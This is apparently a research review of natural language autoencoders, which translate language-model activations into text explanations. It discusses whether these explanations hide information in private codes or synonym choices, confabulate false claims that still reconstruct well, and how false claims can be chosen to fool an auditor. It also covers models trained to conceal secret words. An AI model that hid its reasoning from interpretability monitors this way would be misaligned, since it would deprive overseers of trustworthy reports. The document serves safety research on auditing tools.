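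Lek and colleagues measured what an outsider can learn from the text. They trained NLAs on three open models and gave the explanations to another language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, along with questions about the source. For comparison, the model also answered using the explanation of a closely related source with a different answer, such as one in which Bob lent Alice a book rather than Alice lending one to Bob. The correct explanation's advantage rose from 0.6–1.1 nats after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 nats within a few hundred updates. Training therefore made the explanations more informative to an outsider, though it may also have added information that an outsider couldn't use.

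### Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles

*Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (Chalnev, 2026) independently developed nearly the same method. The source is an activation from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, and the message has 128 tokens. The warm start uses questions about activations and practice at guessing the surrounding tokens, but no summaries. The writer then trains with reinforcement learning for 4,000 steps, producing four descriptions of each activation.

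The main difference affecting hidden information is the reference model in the KL penalty. Chalnev compares the writer with the original Qwen3-8B, which receives only the generated text, without the prompt or the activation. By the identity from Poole and colleagues, the penalty for a given amount of information is therefore the same whether the text states it plainly or hides it in a code.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' reference takes the activation as input, so it can favour openness, as in the quarterly-report example. But if the warm start happened to leave the writer more likely to use "large" for one kind of activation, the reader can learn that pattern and the writer incurs no penalty for it.

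To check whether the descriptions were specific, Chalnev generated one for each of 1,000 activations, ran it through the reader and found the original activation nearest to the reader's output. This was the correct one 95.7 percent of the time. That accuracy requires only about 9.3 bits of information per description, and ten free choices between two words could supply that much even if the description contained no true statements. Chalnev also treats the result as a sign that the round trip works, not that the descriptions are good.

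In the next test, GPT-5, which had no part in the training, answered yes-or-no questions from each description. It was also given weights showing which words the trained reader had relied on most. Chalnev compared its accuracy with that of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations. The table gives accuracy in percent for activations at the last token.

| Question | Probe on the activation | GPT-5 with the description |
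|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 88.5 | 72.5 |
| Gender of the person described | 81.0 | 61.3 |
| Sports news or other news | 94.2 | 91.5 |
| Past tense or not | 97.5 | 94.5 |
| Singular or plural | 96.2 | 88.5 |
| Language of the text | 99.5 | 50.7 |

The probe outperformed GPT-5 in every comparison. Some information is bound to be lost in 128 tokens, and the language result partly reflects training on English alone, since adding other languages raised it to 78.5 percent. But the table doesn't show whether the writer dropped the missing information or encoded it in a form GPT-5 couldn't interpret. Running the same kind of probe on the reconstructed activations would help tell which happened. If the probe could identify the language from a reconstruction but GPT-5 couldn't identify it from the text, the text would contain a code. Chalnev doesn't report that comparison.

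Chalnev acknowledges two weaknesses in the method. Most descriptions read like guesses at the nearby text. For example, when a word problem had Alice giving apples to Bob, the description had Sarah giving away marbles. The writer can also do its own reasoning. If it guesses a sum from the activation, it may solve it and report an answer that the studied model had not yet reached.

Chalnev also tried to pass the reader's error back through the writer's word choices, using the same kind of approximation as the SEQ3 summarizer, but hadn't got it to work. If it had worked, it would have made training more efficient but weakened one of the main protections against hidden codes in text.

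### What longer training does

The writing in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' explanations got steadily worse during training, even with the KL penalty. Similarly, in Lek and colleagues' runs on open models, writing defects and unsupported claims increased as FVE rose. Neither finding shows that a code had formed, because the reward has no direct term for clear prose and the writer can increase it by dropping a connecting phrase to make room for another detail.

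Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, followed 12 training runs on Qwen3-8B for 500 steps of reinforcement learning. Results improved on every test they tracked during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became less likely to reveal how the model was solving a mathematics problem or to indicate when a passage was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the writer may have replaced this information with details more useful for reconstruction.

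Results on other tests kept improving for most of the training. Some of the models had learned not to reveal a secret word, and the explanations became better at exposing it. After several hundred steps, the writer could apparently still add useful information in plain English. As long as it can, the explanations can become more open while reconstruction improves.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues forecast that enough optimisation would produce a private code. This is plausible because FVE was still below 0.8 and the model will probably learn the easiest statements first. The remaining detail may be hard to describe in English, and an arbitrary convention could convey it in fewer tokens. A KL penalty with a fixed reference should slow this, but developers who want a higher FVE may be tempted to lower the penalty.

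### Paraphrasing inside the training loop

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their rewrites only as a test. A developer could also paraphrase every explanation during training, which would take little compute compared with reinforcement learning on two full language models.

The choice of paraphraser matters because the writer, the reader and the model under study all start from the same weights. They may share associations that affect which adjectives seem natural in a given context, and a closely related paraphraser might preserve those associations. Picking a paraphraser at random for each explanation, from several unrelated model families, would make it harder to find a wording that always survives paraphrasing.

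The drawback is that if the writer learned to hide information in the meaning of an explanation in a way that every paraphraser preserves, testing the finished NLA with paraphrases would no longer reveal anything. Such a code might be hard for the writer to learn when the paraphrasers are very different. But Dingeto's writer encoded information in words like "market" and "mirror" without pressure from any paraphraser, and a competent paraphraser would have kept both words.

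Paraphrasing during training would therefore work best alongside a test with an independent reader, which can expose codes in content. A limited search found no 2026 experiment that trained an NLA through a paraphraser, so it is unknown how much this would lower FVE or whether the writer would adapt.

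## False explanations that still reconstruct well

The warm start of an NLA normally uses summaries that Claude writes from the source text. In an experiment that Denamganaï summarises, Michael Zhang and Alex Turner (2026) instead used false statements to warm-start the writer and the reader, then ran reinforcement learning as usual. The resulting NLA reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, but almost none of its claims were true.

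### A warm start on false statements

Zhang and Turner worked with the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Their prompt asked Claude to identify the features that a language model would use to predict the next words of a text, then write something related but entirely false instead of naming them. Given an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft began in Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. Claude didn't fully comply, because it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly.

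Once training was finished, Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations of 1,000 new passages into claims and scored each claim against its passage. A claim counts as plausible if it is true of the passage, since nobody can directly check whether it is true of the activation.

| Warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
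| False statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning made the falsely started NLA very slightly more truthful. It had a much larger effect on the normal one, which lost nearly two thirds of its plausible claims while its reconstructions improved.

The low figures are probably not due to an unusually strict judge. Lek and colleagues used a different judge on the NLA that Anthropic released for the same model, and found that the source contradicted or did not support 92.6 percent of the NLA's claims. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 does much better, even though its FVE is only 0.61: 64 percent of its thematic claims and 24 percent of its details are supported.

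Training did remove false text that didn't help the reader. In another run, every warm-start summary ended with the Roman senator Cato's demand that Carthage be destroyed. The sentence disappeared from the explanations within 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the run. Zhang and Turner then had Claude express a love of Carthage throughout each summary, which should be harder to remove. After 100 rounds, 9 percent of explanations mentioned the city, and after 200 rounds, 0.6 percent did.

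The explanations were limited to 150 tokens, so a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space that the writer could use for information. A false statement that varies with the source doesn't waste that space, because it can still carry information about the source.

### True fragments, near misses and codes

A few true elements in the false explanations may account for most of the high FVE. One test passage, about combining gym machines with manual resistance exercises, broke off mid-word at "exer". The falsely started NLA described a book on designing exercise programs, but its output also included the correct detail that the text ended in "exer".

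These true elements must mostly be parts of claims that the judge scored as false. If an explanation makes six claims and 0.7 percent of all claims are plausible, only about one explanation in 25 contains a plausible claim. A claim that quotes the last word correctly but misdescribes its role in the sentence can score zero, even though the reader can still learn the word from it.

The end of the text helps the reader a lot. Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on only the last paragraph of Claude's ordinary summaries, which is about the final token, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. Bazzani and Mossing, working with Qwen3-8B, trained a reader to reconstruct activations from the last 12 tokens of the text with no explanation, and it reached 0.64.

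Another possibility is that the false details form a code. Claude's false statements about recipes will differ from its false statements about contracts, so a reader trained on thousands of them can learn which inventions go with which kinds of text. After the warm start, a reader given Claude's false statements already had an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for one given ordinary summaries. The quoted last words must account for some of the 0.33, but the inventions may too.

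If so, this would be covert encoding of the same kind as the imaginary factory whose location depended on the company's margins.

Many false claims fall between these two cases. Calling a web page about exercise a "book on exercise" is wrong, but it still tells the reader the topic. Such a near miss isn't covert, because "exercise" has its ordinary meaning. Šekrst and Geld recount a test on the Claude NLAs that suggests near misses help reconstruction. Deleting a true claim raised the reconstruction error most, but deleting a false claim related to the context raised it more than deleting an unrelated false claim.

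Zhang and Turner trained an NLA to quote the last 64 tokens of the text. The writer was bad at this and produced near misses. FVE was only 0.19 after the warm start, but reinforcement learning raised it to 0.67, the same as a normal NLA trained for comparison. For a text about paleo diet recipes, the writer made up a passage about a paleo cookbook that ended with the correct final token, "macaron". This was a quick experiment, but it suggests that an invented passage with the right topic, tone and ending can be about as useful to the reader as a description.

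### Swapping the details and the reader

Zhang and Turner's result fits all three explanations, but each predicts something different if a researcher changes the false details or the reader.

| Change | If true fragments do the work | If near misses do | If a private code does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap false details for ones from an unrelated text | Little effect | FVE falls | FVE falls |
| Swap them for other false details on the same topic | Little effect | Little effect | FVE falls |
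| Give the text to a reader from another training run | Little effect | Little effect | FVE falls |

Testing a second reader could show whether a code came from Claude's habits or was developed by the original writer and reader during reinforcement learning. The test would need two versions of the second reader, one that started from Claude's false statements and one that started from true summaries. Only the first would have already learned the patterns in Claude's inventions, which would let it decode a code based on Claude's habits.

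Neither Zhang and Turner nor the later papers that discuss their result report these tests on the falsely started NLA. Dingeto ran close versions of them on other NLAs. On the released Qwen NLA, Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims with false alternatives, one at a time. Only 2.1 percent of the replacements lowered the reconstruction score by more than 0.05, and 4.2 percent by more than 0.02. Most of the specific details in that NLA's explanations therefore affect reconstruction very little, whether they are true or false.

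The same kind of test exposed the private codes in Dingeto's artificial stories, but it could miss a code that spreads its information thinly over many details. It is also not very sensitive. In one of Dingeto's controls, the activation was known to contain a particular topic, but the reconstruction score identified it only 28 percent of the time. Careless editing causes false positives. When an earlier editing model also rewrote the text around a claim, the share of claims that appeared to matter rose about sevenfold.

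Denamganaï also summarises a reader swap by Audrey Anurin on released NLAs. One model's reader could still use explanations from another model's writer, but the swap lost the equivalent of roughly 20 to 60 percent of the improvement from reinforcement learning. A private convention could account for part of that loss, but so could ordinary differences between the two models, which makes the size of any convention hard to estimate.

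### Recognising an activation without knowing what is true of it

An auditor who reads an explanation usually knows which activation it came from, but needs to know which of several claims about that activation is true. The round-trip reward does not measure this. Denamganaï tested the difference between identifying an activation and making true claims about it, using a released Qwen NLA and 40 real conversations between users and a chatbot.

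For each conversation, the test compares the writer's explanation with up to eight rival accounts. The NLA's own reader turns every account into a vector, and the account whose vector is closer to the real activation wins the comparison. This is a generous test, because the reader can use any conventions it shares with the writer, and a human auditor couldn't compare the accounts with the activation itself.

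The writer's explanation won all 320 comparisons against explanations of other conversations. Denamganaï then had a model that took no part in the training change one claim in each explanation, and kept only the altered versions that a judge found to differ in meaning. One of them replaced "trademark" with "copyright" and changed nothing else. Against these altered versions, the original won only 60.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With 35 conversations, the 95 percent confidence interval is 47 to 73 percent.

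That 60 percent probably contains some signal. Six ways of mechanically swapping one word, without aiming to make a claim false, gave between 48 and 51 percent. But an auditor could do very little with a signal that weak.

The geometry explains why a false claim costs so little. Changing one token moves the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees on average, and the reconstruction already misses the activation by about 22 degrees. The movement is nearly at right angles to the existing error. If it were exactly at right angles, the new error e would satisfy

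cos e = cos 22° × cos 1.6°

which gives an error of about 22.06 degrees. Denamganaï measured the same increase, 0.06 degrees, for rivals with one altered claim. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased the error by 1.78 degrees, so the reader penalised a true account in different words about 30 times as much as a false account in the same words.

Most outside rewrites barely moved the reconstruction, and the rival explanations kept at least 96 percent of the writer's own tokens, so the reader's unfamiliarity with an outsider's wording doesn't explain the result. However, about 5 percent of the rewrites moved the reconstruction more than a quarter of the way towards another conversation's explanation, and nothing in their text indicated this.

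A bigger problem is that the test assumes the writer's explanation is true. Denamganaï acknowledges this assumption, but it matters here because this NLA appears to be the one for which Lek and colleagues found 92.6 percent of claims unsupported or contradicted. If "trademark" was already wrong, there is no reason to expect the reader to favour it over "copyright". Many comparisons may therefore have been between two false explanations, which would pull the result towards 50 percent even if the reader could tell true explanations from false ones. Repeating the test using only claims that the conversation supports would show whether this happened.

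Someone trying to deceive an auditor could choose false claims that lower the reconstruction score less than random ones do. On an NLA for a small model, Pythia-160M, Dingeto replaced true words in the explanations with words absent from the source, choosing the replacements that kept the score highest. The resulting penalty was about 87 percent smaller than with random replacements.

### Flow-NLA rewards more than the average

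Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims and writing faults increased during training, and that this increase closely followed FVE. An index combining unsupported claims and writing faults correlated with FVE at 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.90 for Apertus-v1.5-8B and 0.96 for Gemma-3-12B. The index and FVE both change as training goes on, so the correlations don't prove that better reconstruction requires more confabulation.

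Flow-NLA, the proposed remedy, changes the reader's task so that the writer gets credit for messages like "east or west" in the compass example. Squared error gives that message no credit because the two directions average to zero.

Flow-NLA adds random noise to the activation and shows the reader both the noisy version and the explanation. The reader estimates the noise, and the procedure covers noise levels from almost none to almost nothing but noise. The writer's reward is

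R = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂(x_λ, λ, z)‖² dλ

where ε is the noise, ε̂ is the reader's estimate of it, x_λ is the noisy activation and z is the explanation. The variable λ is the logarithm of the ratio of signal to noise, and it runs from −8 to 8.

Suppose the activation points east and the noisy version lies halfway between east and north. With no explanation, the reader has to hedge between the two. The message "east or west" rules out north, so the reader's estimate moves east and its error falls. Over all noise levels, the message increases the reward by about 0.69 nats, which equals the one bit of information it carries. More generally, the reward R plus a term that doesn't depend on the explanation is a lower bound on the log-probability of the activation given the explanation. The reward is therefore close to the one in Barber and Agakov's bound.

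The table compares finished NLAs. The accuracy column gives the share of questions about the source text that an outside model answered correctly from the explanation.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing faults per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ordinary | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
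| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Ordinary | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA made the explanations more truthful and better written with almost no loss of accuracy. When the outside model had to predict whether the studied model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, its score with Flow-NLA rose by 2 points for Gemma but fell by 2 for Qwen and 4 for Apertus.

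Most claims were still unsupported. Under Flow-NLA, the share of unsupported claims stayed near or below its level after the warm start, whereas ordinary training raised it by up to 11 points, so the method mainly prevents training from making the explanations worse. It isn't clear why. Lek and colleagues note that the new reward could still favour unsupported wording, and that technical differences between the runs make it hard to attribute the difference to the change of objective alone.

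Flow-NLA does nothing to discourage covert encoding. It rewards the writer for information that an ordinary NLA, trained with squared error, would ignore, whether that information is open or hidden. A synonym code could therefore earn a higher reward under Flow-NLA than under squared error. Lek and colleagues tested what an outsider learns from the text, but they don't report comparing that with what the trained reader learns.

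### Paying the writer for true claims

A more direct remedy is to reward accuracy. Bazzani and Mossing took NLAs that had completed 500 rounds of reinforcement learning and trained them for 50 more with an additional reward. Claude Opus 4.8 saw the source text, four possible continuations and a group of eight explanations, and gave each explanation a score s from 1 to 9 for accuracy. The training added

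0.0213 × (s − 5) / 4

to the reconstruction reward. They chose the weight so that the judge's score accounted for about half of the variation in the total.

The extra training made claims about the text substantially more accurate. The explanations became less likely to name a concept artificially added to the model's activations, but Bazzani and Mossing saw no other meaningful decline.

An earlier attempt penalised false claims throughout training and had a worse outcome. The explanations contained fewer false claims mainly because they made fewer definite ones. For example, one source text announced an event of Cornell's Korean language program. The ordinary NLA placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the NLA with constant supervision mentioned only an academic event in a "likely university setting". That is true, but an auditor could guess it from almost any word of the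 announcement. With the 50-round version, the judge's vagueness score rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

The judge in the 50-round version was instructed to give almost no credit for vague statements, and to neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state, because it can't check them. The writer therefore has no incentive to make those claims accurate, although they are the ones auditors most want to rely on. The penalty for false details would discourage a code made of them, such as "market" for "forest", but not a code based on choosing between two accurate synonyms.

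Dingeto had less success with other rewards. When he rewarded the writer for claims that the reconstruction depended on, the writer merged and rearranged sentences in response, and a separate check showed no improvement in the claims themselves. Picking the most truthful of five sampled explanations lowered the share of false claims only from 75 to 69 percent, so the writer seldom produces a truthful explanation for a judge to select.

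Dingeto's own remedy, RECAP, changes the training of the model under study and leaves the NLA's training unchanged. As the model trains, small classifiers predict chosen facts from its activations, and the model learns to keep those facts easy to read. In the artificial stories, NLAs trained on such models stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time and developed no private codes. With Pythia-160M, the share of stated words that were in the source rose from 6 to 44 percent.

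RECAP protects only the facts that a developer picks in advance. Its benefit fades within a few hundred training steps after the classifiers are removed, so a developer would have to keep them throughout training. But the result supports one of the conditions for a code. When an activation clearly contains the fact that the writer is supposed to state, a plain statement works, and the pair gains less from using an arbitrary one.

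### Pointing to a state and explaining it

Even an NLA that made only true claims about the text might fail to explain the model. Šekrst and Geld divide an explanation into a part that identifies an activation and a part that characterises what it does. In their example, an explanation identifies a state by its response to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and characterises it as the model deciding to soften bad news. Those words may be all the reader needs to find the right region of activation space. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would not change the score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating someone's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words moved the reconstruction.

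One study examined how Claude Haiku 3.5 names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers replaced the model's internal feature for Texas with one for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The experiment could have shown that the feature did not play the role they proposed. A reconstruction score can't refute an explanation this way. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, so either could score well, but only the first indicates how the model got there.

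Some of Bazzani and Mossing's results support this. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and tested whether NLA explanations revealed that the hint had caused a wrong answer, which depends on what the model would have answered without the hint. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, and none of the changes to the method helped. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues' finding that NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The activations may contain little information of this kind, in which case no reward could train the writer to report it.

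Anthropic's researchers don't treat a good reconstruction as proof that an explanation is true. They advise looking for themes that recur across explanations, treating these as hypotheses and checking them by other means. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), which adapts their approach to another interpretability method, repeats their findings that thematic claims are more often right than specific ones and that claims recurring at neighbouring tokens are more reliable than those that appear once.

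This has worked in practice. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English speakers in another language, and NLA explanations suggested that the model was treating the user as Russian. Investigators then searched the training data and found translated prompts paired with untranslated responses. The explanations helped them find the faulty data, but the evidence that the data were faulty did not depend on what the NLA's reader could reconstruct.

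Tests with planted secrets also show that the explanations can reveal something that isn't in the text. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an NLA trained on an original model explained the activations of copies that had each learned to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The explanations stated the secret word at 14 to 27 percent of positions, depending on the copy. The same text produced a different answer for each secret word, so the explanations can't have been guesses from the text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and had an NLA describe the difference. This recovered the secret word for most of their test models, and further reinforcement learning on such differences improved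 recovery on models not used in training.

Šekrst and Geld answer that explanations are easiest to check in the cases where checking is least important. A researcher who planted a secret word knows what to look for, but nobody has a similar record of what a released model is hiding. Anthropic's evidence that models privately suspect they are being tested illustrates the problem. The NLA measure changes as expected when researchers make prompts more or less realistic, but it would do the same if the activation encoded only that a prompt looked artificial.

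One possible check uses the NLA's own reader. An auditor would edit the part of an explanation that describes what a state does and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score provides no support for that part. If it does, the auditor can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation, as Anthropic did to turn "rabbit" into "mouse", and see whether the model behaves as the edited explanation predicts. This will probably be difficult for small edits. Denamganaï found that a one-word change moves the reconstruction by only 1.6 degrees, so the auditor might have to amplify the difference a great deal, and a large artificial push can change a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the explanation.
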